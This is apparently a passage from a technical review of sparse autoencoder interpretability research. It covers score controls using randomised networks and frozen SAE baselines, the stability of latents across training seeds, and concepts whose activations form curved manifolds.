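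In language models, across 200 nouns, between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone typically stopped firing once adjectives were added. The share that stopped firing grew with each adjective and often with layer depth. Bolik and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. TopK SAEs could not have kept all of the noun's latents while adding new ones for the adjectives, because $k$ is fixed and each new active latent has to displace an old one.

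The network may be responsible for part of this. Attention copies information from the adjective to the noun, which changes the noun's activation, so a latent that stops firing may correctly reflect the change. Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle of the network had been active earlier. At the point of loss, the encoder's raw values for most of these were close to zero, so the latents had faded rather than been actively suppressed. Absorption, in which a latent for yellow shovels takes over from the one for shovels, seems a less likely explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way.

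Overlap between sets of active latents is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by the share of active latents they had in common. These groups usually matched human categories, such as birds, slightly less well than groups based on the raw activations did. Within a category, the overlap had almost no correlation with human judgments of how typical each member is, so it did not reflect, for example, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

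## Interpretability scores on trained and randomised networks

A latent can have an accurate description without reflecting anything the network learned. For example, some of the unstable GPT-2 latents fired on words starting with "Tro". That spelling is a property of the text, so an SAE could learn such a latent from any network that gives each token its own vector. High scores on trained networks therefore don't measure how much of what the latents describe comes from training.

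Researchers can test this by randomising the network's weights, training a new SAE on the resulting activations and scoring its latents the same way. The score should fall if it measures learned structure. If it stays high, something that survives randomisation, such as the statistics of the text or the network's architecture, is enough to produce it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues earlier used a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Two sets of latents can get the same score for different reasons, so the check tests the score and not the trained network's latents.

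### What each control removes

Heap and colleagues ran this test on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomised including embeddings | Random | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
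| Step 0 | As they were before training | As it was before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New Gaussian noise at every occurrence |

Re-randomising a weight matrix meant replacing its entries with Gaussian numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. This removes the learned pattern but keeps the overall size of the weights, which is also a result of training. If the embeddings stay as trained, the network also keeps whatever training put into them, such as similar vectors for related words. Only the network at step 0, whose weights and embeddings are all still at their initial values, contains nothing from training.

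On several measures of reconstruction, the re-randomised networks were closer to the trained network than the network at step 0 was. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because weights change size during training. If so, comparing a trained network only with its own starting weights would confuse the effects of learned structure with those of weight size.

The SAEs were TopK with $k = 32$, and most were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. They had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 explained 100 random latents and then scored the explanations. The main score was the AUROC for fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

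### Scores on Pythia

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5, which is chance level. Detection scoring gave similar results. Trained and randomised networks differed more in small models, and in Pythia-70M the randomised networks scored relatively low. But Heap and colleagues report that the scores already fail to distinguish trained from randomised networks at 410 million parameters.

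The paper shows the averages only as curves, but it also prints the scores of two randomly chosen latents per layer for several versions of Pythia-6.9B. These scores average 0.85 for the trained network (16 latents), 0.87 for each of the two re-randomised networks, and 0.49 for the noise control. The trained network's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents should be accurate to within about 0.02. The random choice of latents is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large gap between the trained and re-randomised networks in the main results.

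The similarity also remained when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as many tokens for two of the models, and when they varied the width and $k$ for Pythia-160M. They used several seeds only for Pythia-70M.

Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues speculate that this is because larger models had wider SAEs, whose latents can be more specific. One of their experiments fits this explanation poorly but does not rule it out. For Pythia-1B, they also trained SAEs with 4,096 latents instead of 131,072 and with $k = 4$. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their interpretability scores were similar. The lower $k$ may have made the latents more specific and offset the loss of width.

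Explained variance was also more similar between trained and randomised networks than between either and the noise control, which was often far harder to reconstruct. Another common metric measures how much worse the network predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is not useful here because a randomised network predicts badly even with the original activations.

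### Why random weights still give describable latents

The fully re-randomised network and the noise control both start from Gaussian vectors, but the network has only about 50,000 distinct input vectors, one per token in Pythia's vocabulary. A common token therefore produces the same input vector thousands of times. An SAE can reduce its error by devoting a latent to that vector, and the latent will then fire on a single token.

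Random layers mostly preserve this arrangement. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the token's original vector is still part of it at later layers. The feedforward part of the first layer also gives the same output for the same token. Attention mixes in other tokens, but with random weights it doesn't systematically favour the relevant ones. If it averages evenly over $n$ unrelated vectors of equal length, the result is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one of them, or a tenth as long for 100 tokens. This is a rough guide, since attention with random weights need not be even. This explanation fits the toy models of Heap and colleagues, in which random layers preserved the sparse structure of their input and may have increased it.

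A randomised network is therefore not an unstructured source of activations. Its directions are arbitrary, but they recur with the text.

The noise control removes this recurrence, which makes explanations based on the text useless. Its low scores show that the scoring pipeline does not reward every set of latents, but not that the score detects structure in activations generally. For instance, all five printed examples for one latent from layer 28 of the noise control come from the start of an input, so the latent may respond to position, which the noise leaves intact. The explainer described it as various parts of speech, and it scored 0.506.

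Most of the printed latents from randomised networks are simple. One from layer 24 of the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "vegetables" and scores 0.960. Another, from layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, fires on the ampersand and scores 1.000. An explanation of the form "fires on this word" is easy to write and apply, and the score includes no penalty for trivial explanations.

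An explanation can score highly without identifying one common concept. The explanation of one latent from the fully re-randomised network lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" and scores 0.915. A scorer can use this list to predict where the latent fires, although the words have nothing obvious in common.

Another explanation scored 0.946 but seems wrong. It describes "polite expressions of gratitude", but all five examples printed for the latent contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The printed examples may be unrepresentative. The scorer may also have been able to find the correctly marked snippets without a good explanation, because it received several at once and the correct marks all fell on the same fragment. That would give latents for single tokens another advantage.

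### Token entropy as a test of abstractness

Heap and colleagues expected training to produce more abstract latents, even if the average score did not show it. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the examples used to explain it. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

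The measure is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The reported values for individual latents are all below 1, so the measure appears to have been rescaled.

In trained networks, token entropy rose with depth. In randomised networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their later layers still produced latents that fire on one or a few tokens. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fire regardless of the token.

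The printed latents from Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. Each figure in this table averages only eight latents, two from each of four layers, so small differences mean little.

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
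| Re-randomised including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained network's latents are far less tied to single tokens than those of the randomised networks, and they also have lower interpretability scores. If this holds beyond these few latents, the score partly penalises the abstraction researchers hope to find, since an abstract latent is harder to describe than one for "vegetables". A method could then raise the average score just by producing more latents for single tokens.

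Entropy alone does not identify abstract latents either. In the later layers, the trained network has the same average entropy as the noise control, whose latents have no meaning. Entropy and interpretability scores are more informative together. In randomised networks, latents with higher entropy tended to score worse, which suggests that when a latent fired on many tokens, the explainer usually could not find what those tokens had in common. The link was weaker in the trained network, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores.

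One such latent, from layer 20 of the trained network, has an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900. According to its explanation, it fires on parts of surnames, but the printed examples all concern actresses, such as Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. The SAE could not infer from a single token that a surname belongs to an actress, so the network must have supplied that information, either from the surrounding text or from what it learned in training.

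Entropy can also miss abstraction. A latent that fires only on "bank", and only when the word means a riverbank, would have zero entropy even though it depends on context that the token does not provide. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a larger study of trained models, supports part of their result. It covers 3.5 million latents in five models and finds that latents for a single vocabulary item and its variants concentrate in layer 0, as expected if trained networks build more complex features in deeper layers.

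Heap and colleagues published the final version of their paper at ICLR in 2026. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The final title is about the metrics instead, and their evidence supports this more cautious claim. They conclude that a high average score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They state that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in randomised ones. All their main results come from one family of models, one text dataset and one explainer model, so the size of the gap could differ elsewhere.

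### Earlier controls that did find a difference

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and randomised networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the feedforward neurons of a one-layer language model and, as a control, on those of the same model with random weights. Many latents from the randomised model fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a convincing interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

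According to Heap and colleagues, automatic interpretability scores also separated the trained and random one-layer models well. They see this as consistent with the wider gap they found in small models. The source of the activations may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used 512 neurons inside the feedforward layer, whereas the residual stream still contains each token's own vector, so single-token latents are easy to learn from it.

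The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found many single-token latents in randomised networks and found that training adds something more complex. The average score for a randomised network will be high if most of its latents fire on single tokens and low if many fire on arbitrary contexts.

The other contrary result is from 2024, when Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned to predict chess and Othello moves, and on versions of those networks with random weights. The SAEs on the trained networks were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure. Heap and colleagues attribute this contrary result to the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once,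 need not be rare in the same way.

Another possible explanation for the random networks' poor results is that the test measured something they had not computed. Karvonen and colleagues checked the latents against known facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on a particular square. The latest move often does not reveal such a fact, so the network has to compute it from the earlier moves. A latent that recognises a single move would fail this test, whereas a latent that recognises a single word does very well in fuzzing. A language task with known answers that depend on context could separate trained and randomised networks in the same way.

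### Randomising the SAE instead of the network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same logic to the SAE. Anton Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and fixed part of the SAE at random values. If a score showed that an SAE had learned meaningful latents, it should drop when the SAE can't learn them. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
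- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent reads a fixed random direction, so training can adjust its threshold and its decoder direction but not what it responds to.

Their main experiments used SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. GPT-4o mini explained 200 latents from each SAE and judged whether each latent would fire on each of 100 snippets, half of which activated it. For BatchTopK, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

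This difference makes sense because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder could learn freely in both decoder baselines, so their high scores show that a latent can be interpretable without a well-learned decoder direction. The SAE with the frozen encoder tests whether a latent needs a learned activation pattern, and most of its latents scored poorly. Some still scored well, possibly because a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a few related tokens by chance.

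Korznikov and colleagues also used two tests that do not involve explanations. In sparse probing, they chose the latents that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trained a simple classifier on them. Guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, they copied latent values from one word to another to change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit to "Paris" might change its country to Japan while its language stays French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The table gives their results for BatchTopK. For each baseline, it shows the better of two kinds of random start, as in their main comparison.

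| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 in probing and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder does best in probing but is much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder is as good as the trained SAE at editing but loses more in probing, especially with five latents.

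Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for causal editing, across three layers of two models. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The baselines still score well above guessing in probing, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

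The editing results need more caution because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, as it would change no target facts and damage no others. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and its baselines score between 0.491 and 0.509. These scores are similar because the edits hardly work with any of the SAEs. At layer 12, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is also close to 0.5. Among the baselines, only the soft-frozen decoder at layer 12 convincingly matches the trained SAE at editing.

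That decoder is less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$ that training can choose. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment, but a cosine of 0.6 is far more than the 0.1 or so that the best of 73,728 random directions would reach.

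The paper also tests stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. Partial learning of the directions therefore can't fully explain the baseline's scores, although the encoder could still learn.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between them on each metric. The gap is more informative than the SAE's score alone because it shows what learning adds.

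The soft-frozen decoder also shows that latents can be interpretable without being stable. Suppose two runs start from different random directions, and a latent in each is turned as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature. Their random parts are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two latents is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. This is below the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so hardly any latent in such an SAE could count as stable. Yet its latents are almost as easy to describe as those of a fully trained SAE.

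## Stability of latents on trained and randomised networks

SAEs trained on a randomised network often produce latents that score as well for interpretability as those from the trained network. If these latents also reappeared as often across seeds, we could not use either measurement to distinguish what the network learned from what comes from the text and the architecture.

### The GPT-2 control

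Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, using the same architecture and SAE settings as for the trained GPT-2, and counted stable and unstable latents at a series of cosine thresholds. They call this a dead-salmon control, after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

On the trained network, a large share of latents stayed stable across a wide range of thresholds. On the random network, the stable share was far smaller, and most latents were unstable. The paper gives these results only as curves, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The range of thresholds matters because a gap at 0.7 alone could arise if the random network's latents usually matched at, say, 0.65, just below the threshold.

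Detection scores would not have reliably shown the difference, since SAEs on the random GPT-2 could also score highly. This part of the result is weak if the control used the same lenient test as the main experiment. The evidence from Pythia is stronger because a scorer cannot get a high AUROC by always answering "yes".

In the abstract of the conference version, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as "a practical faithfulness filter and null check". The control mainly supports its use as a null check, which only requires stability to distinguish a trained network from a random one. A filter has to identify which individual latents reflect something the trained network learned, and a comparison of two totals doesn't show that.

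### Trained weights, random weights and noise

The table combines these results with the Pythia scores of Heap and colleagues, including those for their noise control.

| Source of activations | Interpretability | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | High scores on Pythia and GPT-2 | Large stable share on GPT-2, and on most settings of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B |
| Random weights | Similar to trained weights on larger Pythia models; high scores possible on GPT-2 | Stable share collapses on GPT-2; no result for Pythia |
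| Fresh noise for every token | Near chance on Pythia; no result for GPT-2 | No result for either model |

GPT-2 is the only model here with measurements of both stability and interpretability on both trained and random weights. Heap and colleagues used five seeds for Pythia-70M, but they report how much the scores varied across seeds, not whether the latents matched.

Inferring the missing result for Pythia from the result for GPT-2 would be risky. The widest SAEs on Pythia had enough latents to give every token its own, but those on GPT-2 did not. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's vector. The single-token latents of a randomised Pythia might therefore be quite stable.

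The missing stability result for noise is also hard to predict. SAEs trained on isotropic noise should agree only by chance, but the noise in this control passes through trained layers before it reaches the SAE. These layers stretch some directions more than others and may add recurring directions. If latents from this control reappeared across seeds, their stability would have to come from the weights or from position, because the input contains no language.

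### Why a describable latent may not reappear

One possible explanation is that different runs group tokens differently, as they may also do in the early layers of the trained GPT-2. There are about 50,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of latents. In a network with random embeddings, the vectors for "fog", "meals" and "core" are no more similar than those of any other three tokens, so which tokens share a latent could easily depend on the starting weights. This is an inference that Gerasimov and colleagues did not test.

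Suppose each latent points along the average of three token vectors, and all token vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Two latents from different runs that share two of their three tokens have a cosine similarity of 2/3, just below the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so these latents match only if all three tokens are the same. A language model could still describe each latent by listing its three tokens, and a scorer could use that list to predict where the latent fires. Two runs could therefore each learn thousands of latents that are interpretable in this way but have almost none in common.

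Real SAEs are less simple than this because, with 64 latents active at a time, a token doesn't have to be represented by just one. If each token always activated a fixed set of 64 latents, the average latent would fire on about 200 different tokens. A short list could not include them all, but it might include the few that activate the latent most strongly. In the main GPT-2 experiment, 10 of the 15 snippets that the explainer received were the latent's strongest examples. For the widest SAEs on Pythia, with 32 active latents, the same calculation gives only about six tokens per latent.

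A second possible explanation is the number of active latents. An activation in a random GPT-2 contains the token's vector, a vector for its position and a mixture of earlier tokens that attention adds. One latent could represent the token and another the position, which would leave 62 to reconstruct the mixture. A sum of many unrelated vectors is close to Gaussian noise, so different runs would be unlikely to learn the same latents for it.

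Stability can collapse even on a trained network if too many latents are active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64.2% with $k = 64$ active latents, 55.7% with $k = 128$ and 3.4% with $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. The network was the same throughout, so a low stable share does not imply that the network has learned nothing for an SAE to find. For a random GPT-2, 64 active latents may be as excessive as 256 are for a trained Pythia-70M.

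SAEs on the random network may also need more training. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between their decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70M experiment, the share of stable latents, excluding those that matched in only one of the other two runs, rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of SAE training up to 10 billion tokens, but only for the trained GPT-2.

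Further experiments on the random GPT-2 could separate these explanations:

- **Grouping of tokens.** Widening the SAE well beyond 50,000 latents, with $k$ fixed, should raise stability.
- **Too many active latents.** Lowering $k$ should raise stability at the existing width.
- **Slow convergence.** The stable share should keep rising with more training.

If agreement between runs increased with width, that would be a distinctive sign of grouping, because on trained networks it often decreases. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another run was 91.8% at 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAE also had twice as many active latents, so width may not account for the whole fall. A more direct test of grouping would be to list the tokens that activate each latent in two runs and check whether the unmatched latents divide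 up the same tokens differently.

Grouping could also explain some of the unstable latents in the trained GPT-2, many of which fire on fragments of words. Several of their explanations look like attempts to find a pattern in an arbitrary group. One lists words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". Another describes parts of names beginning with "Alfred", "styl", "transc" or "University". A third describes partial words with double letters in the middle, but only two of its seven examples, "Perr" and "Bonni", contain a double letter. All three scored above 0.7 for detection.

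This resemblance doesn't establish a common cause. Researchers could test for one by running the trained and random GPT-2 on the same text and correlating their latents' activations. Comparing decoder directions wouldn't work, because the two networks have unrelated directions for the same token. If the trained network's unstable latents had counterparts in the random network more often than its stable latents did, that would suggest that the unstable latents and their counterparts both come from the text.

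### From stability to learned structure

The best argument for treating stability as a sign of learning comes from comparing the trained and random GPT-2, which have the same architecture and receive the same text. If the architecture and text were enough to make latents stable, the random network should also have a large share of stable latents, but it does not. Most stable latents in the trained network therefore seem to depend on something that training changed.

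The difference between trained and randomised networks need not come from learned concepts. Training also changes the size of the activations and how evenly their variance is spread over directions. Size is an unlikely explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues normalise the activations by their mean and standard deviation before training the SAEs. Removing the mean also prevents a known distortion of cosine similarity, in which directions close to a large shared mean can look similar whatever else they represent. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters. The cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after the mean activation was subtracted.

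Even after normalisation, the trained network's variance could be concentrated in fewer directions than the random network's, and that alone could produce more matches between seeds. Training SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the trained GPT-2's activations would test this. If few latents were stable, the spread of variance could not explain the trained network's result. Liu provides indirect evidence on a related question, whether the ratio of latents to effective rank affects stability. On a trained Pythia-410M, SAEs with 1.3 to 10 times as many latents as the effective rank all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the agreement of random dictionaries, provided they trained for long enough. This suggests that the ratio matters little for a trained network, but it may matter for a random one.

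How the network is randomised could also matter, as it did for reconstruction on Pythia. Heap and colleagues' version with trained embeddings would be particularly informative about stability, because related words have similar vectors, which makes every run more likely to group those words in the same way. If this version had many more stable latents than one with random embeddings, much of the stability would come from relations between words that training had put into the embeddings, and would not require the later layers to have learned anything.

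The GPT-2 control uses only decoder cosine to match latents. On trained networks, this criterion seems to identify genuine matches. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. When they rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys its relation to the other dictionary, no pair reached the 0.7 threshold.

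On the random network, latents that fail to match may still partly agree. In the example of grouped tokens, two latents with a cosine below 0.7 still fire on two of the same three tokens. Comparing activations would show how common such partial agreement is. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting agreement between activations alongside decoder similarity, and comparing decoder similarity with the level expected from random dictionaries. With limited training, its SAEs had decoder similarities within 1.5% of that random level, even though their reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but the measures based on activations and function lagged behind.

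McCann (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch between separately trained transformers. By decoder cosine, 98% of SAE directions matched, yet an SAE from one network had negative explained variance on another's activations, meaning it did worse than always predicting their mean. This result compares different networks rather than different SAE seeds on one network. It is also puzzling, because McCann says the networks' activations differ by an essentially random rotation, which should destroy most cosine matches in a high-dimensional space.

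The stable share also depends on whether it includes dead latents, which are unlikely to match across runs. A random network with more dead latents would look less stable for that reason alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. Reporting the stable share among live latents would remove this problem.

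Counting every live latent equally can still hide stability among the latents that fire most often. A few hundred very common tokens make up about half of ordinary English text, and latents for them might reappear even on a random network. But 500 such latents would be only 3% of the dictionary, so the share of stable latents could fall sharply even if the SAEs handled much of the text in the same way. Weighting latents by how often they fire would show whether this happens.

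Some trained networks also have SAEs that disagree across seeds. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve the equations of physical systems, with three SAEs for each network. Directions matched between SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Yet a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds, which suggests the networks had learned something consistent that individual latents did not capture. The zinc-binding latents in Boltz-1 raise the same problem for a stability filter.

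Stable latents can also occur without any learning, as they did on Nelson and colleagues' random vectors. A randomised Pythia might behave similarly if its SAE has a latent for every token. Its latents could then be stable and easy to describe, but a researcher would still have to compare them with the trained network to find out whether they reflected anything it had learned.

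## Structure that a sparse autoencoder does not fit

Activations can be highly structured and still give unstable latents if the structure is something other than a sparse sum of separate directions.

### Concepts that form curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studies concepts whose activations form a manifold, a curved set with few dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that varied mainly in one respect, such as temperature, colour or year, and plotted the layer 19 activations along their principal components. The activations for the 420 prompts that combined a weekday with a time of day formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. These shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation in small steps from the centre of the Wednesday prompts to the centre of the Thursday prompts changed the model's predictions smoothly.

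They argue that such concepts could explain some of the instability of latents, because many sets of latents can represent the same shape. Suppose that the seven days lie evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and that an SAE has three latents for them, of which one is active at a time. The error is lowest if the latents divide the week into two pairs and a group of three, and each latent points to the middle of its group. The week can start on any day, so there are seven equally good solutions. Here are two of them:

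| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday | Friday, Saturday, Sunday |
| Run B | Tuesday, Wednesday | Thursday, Friday | Saturday, Sunday, Monday |

Both runs miss 28% of the squared length of the activations. Every latent in run A is at least 51.4 degrees from every latent in run B, a cosine of 0.62 or less, so the two runs have no matches at the usual threshold of 0.7. All six latents would still be easy to describe.

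With seven latents, two runs should agree. One latent per day gives no error, whereas rotating all seven halfway toward the next day would leave 19% of the squared length unreconstructed. Llama may be close to this case, since Bhalla and colleagues found latents that were selective for single days.

If the activations fill the whole circle, for example because they also vary with the time of day, seven evenly spaced latents have the same error, about 6%, at any rotation. One run could have a latent centred on Tuesday noon and another a latent centred on Tuesday midnight. With latents this closely spaced, none can be more than 25.7 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine of 0.90, so every latent would count as stable even though the two runs divide the circle differently.

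Concepts with more dimensions are more likely to lower measured stability. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, a latent matches a quarter of all directions in a plane but only 0.8% of those in ten dimensions. If a ten-dimensional concept had no preferred directions and each run used 20 latents for it, on average at most about a sixth of the latents from one run would have a match in another.

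Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" for cases where one small group of latents spans the whole shape and fires at every point, and "shattering" for cases where each latent covers its own stretch. In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire at each point. Capturing a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents instead of two because latent values can't be negative. The paper's theorem on capture does not account for this.

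To test the distinction, they built activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes active at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Their capture score measures how well $n$ latents can reconstruct a shape that spans $n$ dimensions. It was highest near $k = 4$, and larger values of $k$ led to dilution. This peak is surprising because four shapes together span about ten dimensions, which four active latents cannot cover. A high score therefore shows that a few latents explain much of a shape, but those latents need not all fire at every point on it.

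On Llama, they trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Reconstructions of the manifolds kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions, which they interpret as dilution. On the helix of years, some latents fired on every tenth year and others indicated the decade. The first group may just respond to the final digit, because Llama 3 splits "1987" into the tokens "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token.

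None of these experiments compares SAEs trained from different seeds. The closest one compares types of SAE, and found that decoder directions aligned only weakly but the codes for points on a given manifold aligned strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents. However, any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve the shape in its codes, so the codes should align strongly even if the latents are arbitrary. SAEs with partly frozen random directions would be a useful control.

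If the group of latents is what recurs, researchers need a way to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big) .$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. After allowing for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, but decoder cosine similarity did not. Latents for one concept may point in quite different directions, so comparing latents one by one across runs can fail to match two groups that cover the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues regard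 grouping latents by their couplings as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the couplings.

### How many latents a curve can use up

The loss can reward an SAE for dividing a curve ever more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. The reason is that a point between two latents needs a little of both. If $n$ evenly spaced latents reconstruct a circle of radius 1 exactly, the average sum of their values is

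$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n} ,$$

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24.

Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE could use most of its latents on common manifolds and miss rarer features. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

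A circle is unlikely to have such a large effect. By the formula above, the excess penalty shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ is about 2, far above the $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the simulation. If the excess depends on the squared distance between neighbouring latents in higher dimensions too, $\beta$ would be $2/D$ for a $D$-dimensional manifold, which is below 0.5 only when $D$ is greater than 4.

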